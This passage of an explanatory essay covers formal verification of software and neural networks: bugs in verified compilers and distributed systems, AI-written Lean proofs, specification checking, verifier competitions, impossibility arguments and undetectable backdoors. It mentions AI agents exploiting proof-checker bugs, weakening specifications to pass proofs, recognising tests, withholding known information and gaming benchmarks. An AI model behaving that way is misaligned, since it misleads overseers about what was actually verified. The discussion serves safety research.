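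The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

CompCert also had bugs, but only outside the parts covered by its proof. Six were in an early, unverified stage. In one of these, the program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled test came out false because CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, which made it very large. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

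Two other bugs came from the model of the processor, which, like the published proof of binary search, left out a limit on the size of a number. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it can go no lower than −32,768. No wrong program resulted, because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, though it found many in those of the other compilers. By early 2011, the researchers had tested CompCert's newest version for about six years of processor time without finding a mistranslation. This is strong evidence, because the same tool found such errors in every commercial compiler within hours. The tests didn't cover all of C, since Csmith's programs used no text strings, recursion or decimal numbers. John Regehr, who took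 part in the study, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also requires checking that its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

### Sixteen bugs at the edges of the proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified programs that let several computers share data and agree on it even when some of them fail. The programs were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, all research prototypes. The researchers read the code and tested it with delayed, duplicated and lost messages. They found 16 bugs:

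| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its saved data before it had safely written the new copy |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the program searching for a proof had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet its specification |
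| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. These rules are notoriously hard to program correctly. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

But those 12 were among 555 bugs reported in the four systems that year, and another 390 were in the management tools and the parts that store data on each computer. A perfect proof of the protocols alone would therefore have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, though perhaps some of the most damaging ones. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users.

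The bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's programmers assumed that one read from the network would return a complete request, and the server crashed when it received half of one. Another bug let a user hide a second command inside the text of the first, much as in SQL injection. Three bugs involved saving data to disk. According to *QED at Large* (2020), other researchers had already verified whole file systems by then, including FSCQ (2015), which comes with guarantees about crashes. Using a verified file system would leave less of the code unverified.

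One crash occurred in code that a tool had generated directly from the verified part of Verdi. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of a type of working memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The list was correct, but the proof had treated memory as unlimited.

The bugs in the tools are more worrying, because they could make an unchecked program look proved. IronFleet came with an automatic prover that could not start because the prover was 64-bit and some of the files it needed were 32-bit. The tool that ran the prover read a first message reporting no errors and stopped before reading the second, which reported that the prover had crashed. It then reported that the program was correct, as it would have for any program. The fault was outside the verifier's logical core. Fonseca and colleagues recommend occasionally giving a verifier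 false statements to check that it rejects them.

### Whether anyone has to read the proof

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to program verification in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a written proof isn't enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Mathematicians become more confident as other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues and use the result in their own work, which also exposes many errors. The three argued that proofs about programs would never earn the same confidence, because they are so long and dull that hardly anyone would read them.

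Critics of formal verification were right that nobody reads its proofs. The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, says a printout would be half a metre high. The usual answer to this objection is that a program called a proof checker checks the proof instead of human readers.

Recent work in mathematics lets us compare the two. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians published its proof in more than 500 articles. The company Axiom Math had AI agents rewrite this proof in Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that this exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments and many trivial ones. Decades of expert reading had not removed them. The theorem still turned out to be true. This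 fits the account of De Millo and colleagues fairly well, since mathematicians' trust had never depended on every line being right.

A small error in a published proof is often easy to fix, and the theorem still holds, but a small error in a program may be all that an attacker needs, as the simple slips in seL4 showed. Checking every step therefore matters more for software than for mathematics.

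Proof checkers can also contain faults. Verdi and Chapar rely on the proof assistant Coq, and *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) reports that people have found about one critical bug a year in it. People are unlikely to run into such a bug by accident, but an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find one and use it. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker makes such a bug much harder to exploit.

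The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof can establish facts about an abstract model, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show that a machine behaves as the model does. CompCert's missing 16-bit limit is a good example of this problem.

Klein and colleagues agree that verification always rests on assumptions. But a proof can make those assumptions few enough to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the parts of verified systems that the proofs don't cover, and these tests can detect 13 of the 16 bugs the researchers had found. Fetzer's objection is a good reason to keep testing verified software, and the record so far suggests concentrating the tests on those parts.

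### The cost of a proof, before and after AI

In a 2017 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Derek Jones objected that verified systems should be compared with systems that received the same resources in some other form. Proof used to look labor-intensive by that standard. Designing and programming seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into general tools that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take 8 person-years including its proof, twice their estimate for ordinary development.

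Later changes could also take a lot of work. One new operation took a day to program and less than a week to prove. But a change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a year to prove, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. A project that releases new features every few weeks could not have worked this way.

AI systems have since made proofs much faster to write, most visibly in mathematics. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people needed six years to write a computer-checked proof of one large theorem about groups. In 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to prove that theorem and three more in about seven months.

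In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional advice from one researcher. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. By November, a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the model's time as 30 hours.

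The first of these proofs took about six billion output tokens (pieces of text). At Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, $40 per million output tokens, that would cost about $240,000, not counting the text the agents read. Axiom's agents then wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

The seL4 proof is about 1.5% as long as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so at the same pace the agents would write that many lines in about four hours. This comparison is only a rough guide to how much work it would take to verify a kernel, because the proofs use different languages and AI-written proofs may be longer. Software also differs from mathematics because its invariants are specific to one program and no textbook explains them.

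There is less direct evidence about software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave general AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet, but on only 27% of those in Lean. The Lean figure must be badly out of date, given what AI proved in Lean a year later. The tasks were also much smaller than a kernel, and the models did not have to write the specifications.

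### Checking the specification

Writing seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, less than 2% of the project's effort. If AI systems do the proof and most of the programming, writing the specification could become most of the human work. An undetected mistake in the specification can also do the most damage, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

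The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to check, because Anthropic's team could use a program to confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. They also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, since an added false axiom could have made anything provable. Most software has no public, agreed statement to check its specification against. An operating system kernel's specification runs to thousands of lines, and somebody has to decide whether each line is what users need.

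Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, which may say something people didn't mean or leave out something they did. IronFleet shows how easily readers can disagree about a specification. A computer may resend a delayed message, and users generally expect the server to act on it only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. The developers said they already knew this and didn't consider it a bug, because they defined the relevant guarantee differently. Someone who took "verified" to cover this behavior could still have been badly surprised.

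One way to find such gaps is to break a working program on purpose and run the verifier again. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that the resulting list be in order. If a programmer deleted the line that copies the entries, the program would always return an empty list. The verifier would still accept it, which would reveal that the specification doesn't require the result to contain the original entries. Fonseca and colleagues tried this on IronFleet, changing seven lines so that the server no longer ignored repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. They also automated the method, but in one part of the code their tool needed an average of more than 8,000 attempts to find such a change.

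Another way is to prove something that ought to be false. The same researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value, which nobody who wanted a counter would accept. Proving desirable consequences also helps, as the seL4 team did when it showed that the kernel enforces its access rules. People can also run a specification if it is written in a suitable form. The seL4 team's early version could run real programs on a simulated machine, so the designers could see how the kernel behaved before anyone wrote it in C.

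Methods for checking a specification work best when the code does something that the specification omits, or when somebody thinks of the right consequence to test. They can miss a requirement that nobody considered. For example, researchers had proved that the procedure Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which weakened the encryption. The proof was still valid, but it did not cover whether a device installs each key only once.

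When people wrote proofs themselves, they also reviewed the specification, because struggling with a proof showed them what was wrong with the statement they were trying to prove. While proving the first stage of seL4, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, about half of them because of bugs in the design. When AI agents write the proof, people may no longer learn about such problems, and an agent that can't prove a requirement might weaken it until it can. Somebody therefore has to approve every change to the specification, even if nobody reads the proof.

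Reliability also depends on who writes the specification. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the reliability of verified code partly to redundancy, since a fault gets through only if the code contains it and the specification or the verifier fails to exclude it. If one AI model writes both the code and the specification from the same misunderstanding, the code will match the specification and the proof will succeed. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers who didn't write a specification provide the tests for it, which would apply to AI models as well.

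## What can be proved about a neural network

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert concern code that people wrote with a proof in mind, but nobody writes a neural network's weights. Some researchers argue that proofs of safety for advanced AI are mathematically impossible, though the theorems they cite are mostly about all possible programs or networks. Researchers now produce thousands of proofs about particular networks, but these networks are far smaller than a modern chatbot and the properties proved are narrow.

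### No single method works for every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about the behaviour of programs rather than their text. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

The theorem follows from Turing's result about halting, which has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D must be wrong, so H can't exist.

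Now suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens a certain valve. They could use it to find out whether any program P halts:

1. Write a new program that runs P in a simulation, where P's own actions have no effect.
2. Add an instruction at the end that opens the valve.
3. Give the new program to the checker.

The new program opens the valve only if P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other unsafe action.

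In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this that nobody can make sure a superintelligent AI is safe. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that is sound but not complete, such as one that accepts only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of iterations.

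Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, in ways nobody can predict. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't do this, and that a capable AI would mostly run programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task.

The assumption seems less far-fetched than it did in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs. But people can run each program in a restricted environment with a time limit, and then they need to prove only that the restrictions hold, whatever the program does. CSER also grants that an AI's behaviour may be very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem shows that predicting it is impossible.

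### A single pass always ends

A network that makes one pass from input to output has no halting problem, because it always stops after a fixed list of multiplications, additions and simple functions. A computer stores each input in a limited number of bits, so trying every input would in principle settle any exactly stated question about the outputs.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,398 such pictures.

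A language model makes one pass for each piece of text it produces, so the computation ends if the developer limits the length of the answer. An agent can keep going, store notes in files and run other programs. An agent with no limit on time or storage can carry out any computation that a computer can, and the question of whether it will ever delete a company's backups may be as hard as the halting problem. Limiting both makes the question decidable, but there are so many possible runs that a proof is useful only if it covers a great many of them at once.

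### A network with two units

Verifiers cover many inputs at once by calculating with ranges. Many networks are built from units that use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with two such units:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and someone wants to prove that y is never more than 0.6. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each unit and adds the ranges up:

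| Range of x | ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | At most 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | At most 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | At most 0.5 |

The bounds in the first row don't prove the property, although it is true. Both units can reach 0.5, but one does so only when x is 1 and the other only when x is 0. Interval bounds don't capture this connection. If the verifier splits the range of x in the middle, as in the other two rows, it gets a limit of 0.5 for each half, which proves that y never exceeds 0.6.

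The claim that y is at most 0.4 is false, so no amount of splitting would prove it. A good verifier would return x = 0 as a counterexample, which anyone could check by running the network on that input and getting 0.5.

Better methods track how each unit depends on x. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25. The first unit is therefore at most 0.5x, and the second is at most 0.5 − 0.5x. When the verifier adds these limits, the x terms cancel and leave 0.5, which proves the property without a split. The limit of 0.5 is still loose in the middle, where y is 0, and this kind of looseness can build up in a network with many layers.

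The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" because they badly overestimate the ranges, but that they work well in practice. It also describes a hopeful theoretical result, that a robust network always has a close imitation for which plain interval bounds are good enough. But constructing the imitation probably takes an exponential amount of work.

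### Why the number of cases explodes

Splitting helps because it settles which units are on. A ReLU unit is off when its input is negative, and it then outputs zero. Otherwise it is on and passes its input through. Once the verifier has fixed every unit's state, the network reduces to one linear formula, and a standard method quickly finds the formula's highest value.

Every unit has two states, so each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 10 units has up to 1,024 combinations of states, and one with 300 units has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can skip most of them because many units can't change state over a small range of inputs, and a rough bound is often enough to discard a large group of cases together. This strategy is called branch and bound.

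Probably no verifier can be fast on every neural network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output. The problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed bad input by running the network. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a verifier that was always fast could be used to solve all of them quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

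The two-unit network helps to show why the problem is so hard. Suppose someone has a row of switches, each set to 0 or 1, and a long list of conditions such as "at least one of a, b and c is 1". Deciding whether any setting satisfies the whole list is a famous NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. A network can represent it with two kinds of parts:

- For each condition, a unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c). The result is 1 if all three switches are 0, and 0 if the condition holds. If a condition requires a switch to be 0, the unit uses 1 − a in place of a.
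- For each switch, a copy of the two-unit network tests whether the value is exactly 0 or 1. Its output reaches 0.5 only at those two ends.

If the developer forbids the combination of outputs that means "all conditions hold and every switch is 0 or 1", a verifier that searches for a forbidden output is also solving the puzzle.

This result is about the worst case. It doesn't show that the networks people train are as hard to verify as these puzzles are to solve, just as Rice's theorem doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. Proving a network safe is still harder than proving it unsafe, because no single input demonstrates safety and the proof may have to cover a huge number of cases.

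### What current verifiers can do

The best evidence about ordinary networks comes from an annual competition whose organizers run all the verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

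The table gives results for some of the tasks:

| Task | Weights | Inputs that vary | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled machine in a safe state | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Classifying small pictures, with a very short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84% |
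| Sorting pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Generating road scenes with a car at a given distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |

The average time limit in these tasks ranged from 30 seconds to 17 minutes. Verifiers have improved considerably on the collision networks, which Katz and colleagues used in 2017. At that time, verification took days on some questions and never finished on others. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each.

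How hard a network is to verify depends on how many of its input numbers can vary, and not only on how many weights it has. Only five input numbers could vary for the largest road-scene network, which has 68 million weights, while all 3,072 numbers in each picture could change at once in the 100-class task. The 80% for that task understates what the tools can do, because the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the task and left out pictures that a basic method could already verify. However, many questions in the competition are fairly easy. A deliberately simple tool, included as a baseline, settled 46% of them.

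Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, are still hard to verify. The competition's two transformers, which classify pictures, have only about 70,000 weights each. A language model with 100 billion weights would be more than a million times as large. To make the two easier to verify, their makers gave them two or three layers and replaced one of the usual components with a simpler one.

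### Can people trust the verifiers?

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The organizers recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Agate, a new tool, had 955, but most of them may be due to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples, and its developer has since fixed that bug. But two established tools had 94 and 58.

The true number of wrong proofs could be higher, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. The organizers can show that one tool's proof is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, the false proof counts as correct, much as a flaw survives review when all the reviewers have the same blind spot.

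To catch such errors, the competition includes 100 networks that encode switch puzzles with known answers, and others with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Every property in the previous year's version of the planted test was false, so any reported proof probably meant that the tool had a bug (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

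Rounding causes a further problem, similar to the one in binary search. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds each result. An input very close to the boundary can therefore break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified the exact software version used to decide whether a counterexample is real. This makes the results reproducible, but they acknowledge that it doesn't settle borderline cases for every machine.

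The tool in second place, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI may therefore make verifiers much easier to build, but people may also rely on a verifier whose code nobody has read closely. The organizers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would help with this problem.

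### Local robustness is far from honesty

Many of the competition's questions about pictures concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at a picture if no change to the picture within a set limit alters the label the network gives it. For example, the limit might allow each of the picture's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, to go up or down by at most 2. Local robustness matters because people can often find changes invisible to the eye that make a network mistake one object for another.

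One group of networks in the competition was trained to be robust and easier to verify. One of these networks labelled 84% of unchanged test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right for every change of up to 2 in 66% of all cases. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate on unchanged pictures, but the verifier ran out of time on 14% of them, compared with 7% for the first network. Developers may therefore have to choose between a network that performs better and one they can verify.

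A robustness proof covers up to 10^2,147 versions of one small picture if each pixel value can change by up to 2, but that is only about one in 10^5,251 of all possible pictures of that size. Most of the others are meaningless noise, but they also include every photograph that isn't in the test set.

Some proofs cover much more than the inputs near one example. In the task about controlled machines, the verifier has to show that the machine stays safe when it starts from any state in a given region, much as in the heater example. The networks involved have only a few thousand weights. In a related task about the stability of a small drone, the model of how the drone moves is itself a neural network, so the proof applies to that learned model and not to a real drone.

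The competition's closest approach to honesty is a test based on questions such as "Are you a robot?". A chatbot should recognize these questions in any wording so that it can disclose what it is. The researchers who designed the test proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote many variants of a question, partly with the help of a language model.
2. Another network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
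3. They drew the smallest box around all those lists.
4. The verifier tries to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

A successful proof shows that the classifier classifies every point in the box correctly. It doesn't show that a new wording will land in the box, because nobody has verified the network that turns sentences into numbers. It also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply, so the chatbot could recognize the question and still answer it falsely.

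To prove that a chatbot doesn't deceive people, someone would have to define deception in terms of the network's inputs, outputs and perhaps its internal numbers. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what is true, what the system represents as true and what the listener will come to believe. Seshia and colleagues suggest that writing a specification may be impossible if a component's task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person.

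Narrower requirements may be possible. The competition's new format allows properties that compare two runs of the same network. A developer could use this to require that a model's answer stay the same whether or not its input contains a particular sign that it is being tested. But the developer would have to think of the signs, and a model might recognize a test from one they missed.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

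A verifier works only with a network's numbers. Someone who understands what the network does can sometimes prove more with less work. The two-unit network, for instance, computes the distance between x and 0.5. Anyone who notices this can see that y never exceeds 0.5, without calculating any ranges.

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this idea on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the procedure that a network's weights carry out. The transformers had learned to pick the largest number from a short list, and the researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for them. Running a model on every possible list gives its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows quickly with their length. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of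 four and more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten.

Researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which relied to different degrees on an explanation of how the model works, and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave stronger guarantees. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore be used to test the explanation behind it. An explanation is probably incomplete if it can't be used to prove anything with less computation than trying every input.

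The main difficulty was noise. An explanation describes the useful part of the weights but always leaves a remainder with no apparent pattern. These small leftovers mostly cancel out, but the proof has to cover the case where they all push the answer in the wrong direction. These worst-case errors add up from one step to the next and weaken the guarantee.

Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Gross, later applied the method to networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs, each a pair of rearrangements.

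These proofs are a real achievement. They cover transformers and other networks whose workings people had at least partly understood, but only on tasks with an exact right answer. A guarantee of average accuracy is also weaker than it may sound. A network with a proven accuracy of 95% could still get 720 of the 14,400 pairs wrong, and the proof doesn't prevent someone from deliberately choosing those 720.

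### Claims that safe AI is impossible

Several researchers have argued that no progress of this kind can be enough. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program can be verified and is completely safe. His conclusion is about what he considers the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He holds that partial safety isn't good enough when human survival is at stake.

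That standard is hard for anything to meet. As in the heater example, even a sound proof leaves some risk that its assumptions are false. It is therefore plausible that nobody can get the risk to exactly zero, but that leaves open whether developers could get it low enough. Even if a result holds for the hardest system people might build, developers could build an easier one, if competition allows it.

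*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a limit on verifying that an AI's output follows a policy. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million zeros have a low complexity, whereas a million coin tosses have a high one, because usually no program much shorter than the list itself can reproduce them. The theorem concerns records that contain an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow. For any sound verifier, there is some number n beyond which it can never prove the combined statement "this record follows the policy, and its complexity is greater than n".

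The proof is correct. If the verifier could prove such a statement for a very large n, a small program could search through all its proofs, find the first one about a record that complex, and print the record. That program would be a short description of the record, which contradicts the proof that the record has no short description.

But the argument uses only the second half of the combined statement. That half is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that formal systems can't prove that particular data are very complex. Hasan's conclusion that some safe behaviour is impossible to certify doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that the heater's power must not exceed 10 kilowatts, the input is a million random sensor readings, and the output is 7 kilowatts. The record of this input and output is extremely complex, and perhaps no verifier can prove that it is. Yet any verifier can confirm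 that 7 is less than 10. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which would be pointless if complex records couldn't have such proofs.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes five impossibility claims. One is that checking whether an AI is safe is coNP-complete, so checking a powerful system could take longer than the age of the universe. This is close to Katz and colleagues' result and has the same limitation. Yao assumes that the system can represent any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs, and that the check has to cover every input. Under those assumptions some systems will be extremely hard to check, but developers don't have to build them. The collision networks, for example, belong to a class that is NP-complete to verify, yet verifiers now settle every question about them in under two minutes.

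Yao also claims that safe systems make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This would matter if developers picked systems at random. Suppose a straight line y = ax + b is safe if y never exceeds 10 for any x. A safe line must have a = 0, so a randomly chosen line is almost certainly unsafe. But anyone can draw a safe line, or take an unsafe one and cap y at 10. A gatekeeper similarly restricts an AI's commands to safe ones.

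Yao also argues, more persuasively, that people use machine learning for tasks where they can't write down all the rules. To teach an AI to be safe, they would need examples that cover all the safety rules, which they can't write down either. This doesn't make teaching safety impossible, because people can often recognize a bad result without having listed it in advance, and some safety rules, such as the heater's temperature limit, are simple even when the task isn't. The argument is much stronger for a rule such as "avoid harm", which nobody knows how to state exactly.

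In June 2025, Yao was having the main theorems checked in Lean. A successful check would confirm that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the AI systems people build.

### Planted behaviour that nobody can detect

A theorem from cryptography is a more serious obstacle to verification. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a client who pays someone else to train a network. They proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden behaviour, which the trainer can later set off by changing an input slightly. They have two main results:

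| What the client can examine | Which networks the result covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network's answers | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The weights and training data as well | A few simple types, in which part of the network is random | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time |

In both cases, the client can't tell the altered network from an unaltered one in any practical amount of time. Cryptographers think the assumptions are very likely true, and much of the world's computer security already depends on similar ones.

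The theorem also limits what verifiers can do. When an honest network is robust and an altered copy isn't, a sound verifier can't certify the copy, because the certificate would be false. If the verifier could quickly certify the honest network, the client could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So every sound verifier for networks of this kind must be very slow or fail to certify even the honest ones.

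The result applies only when a trainer deliberately plants the behaviour. It doesn't show that ordinary training could produce anything so well hidden. A developer who controls the whole training process has less to fear from it than a customer who receives a finished model. The stronger version, in which the customer has the weights, doesn't cover large language models. But nobody has proved that language models are exempt, so an inspection that finds nothing in someone else's model can't rule out a planted behaviour.

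It may be possible to make a planted behaviour harmless without finding it. In 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed how to do this for some tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. Suppose the right answer is always a fixed multiple of the input. To get the answer for x, a user can pick a random number r, ask the network about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Even if an attacker has tampered with x, the network receives only numbers that look random, so the hidden behaviour almost never starts. This works because the user can calculate the answer for x from the other two answers. Most of the questions people ask a chatbot are not related in this way.

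## What testing and inspecting a trained model can show

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so developers learn what it will do mainly by testing it and examining its internal workings. They can't understand a trained model by reading its weights, but it is unusually convenient to study in other ways.

### Copying, reading and altering a model

Developers can put a thousand copies of a model in the same situation, or change one word of its instructions and see whether it behaves differently. They can save copies throughout training and look for when a bad behavior began. They can also read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can train variants to test a hypothesis. For example, if they suspect that a model cheats because its training rewarded it for passing tests, they can train another version without that reward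 and compare the two.

Ordinary programs allow most of these checks too:

| Check | Ordinary program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, reset and rerun | Usually easy | Usually easy |
| Compare earlier versions | The history shows each change, often with a reason | Saved copies show when a behaviour appeared, but not why |
| Read the internal state | A debugger shows variables, most of them with names | Tools show activations, which have no names |
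| Alter the internal state | Possible, but a random change often causes a crash | Small changes usually leave the model working |
| Make variants | A programmer edits the code | Developers train the model on different examples |

The main advantage of trained models over programs is that they tolerate changes. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a pattern in a model's activations and measure how its answers shift, while it still produces sensible text. Reading a model's internal state is harder than reading a program's, but it can still reveal information that the model withholds from its answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that acted on the user's gender but refused to reveal it. During one such refusal, the activations contained strong signals for "female". In a program, a variable called user_gender would have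 made this obvious. The researchers also knew roughly what kind of secret to look for, which a developer checking a new model would not.

### What a million clean tests show

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, testers find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

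(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Three thousand failures in a billion uses would hardly matter if each were a slightly rude answer, but they would be serious if each deleted a company's backups.

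The tests also have to be independent. If a million tests consist of 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 rewordings each, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the million tests count as only 1,000, and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

If one of the million tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 in a million. Developers will normally retrain the model and run the tests again, but a clean second run is weak evidence because they changed the model in order to pass those tests, so they need new tests. Cotra (2026) similarly writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that AI companies publish.

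### Uses that the tests leave out

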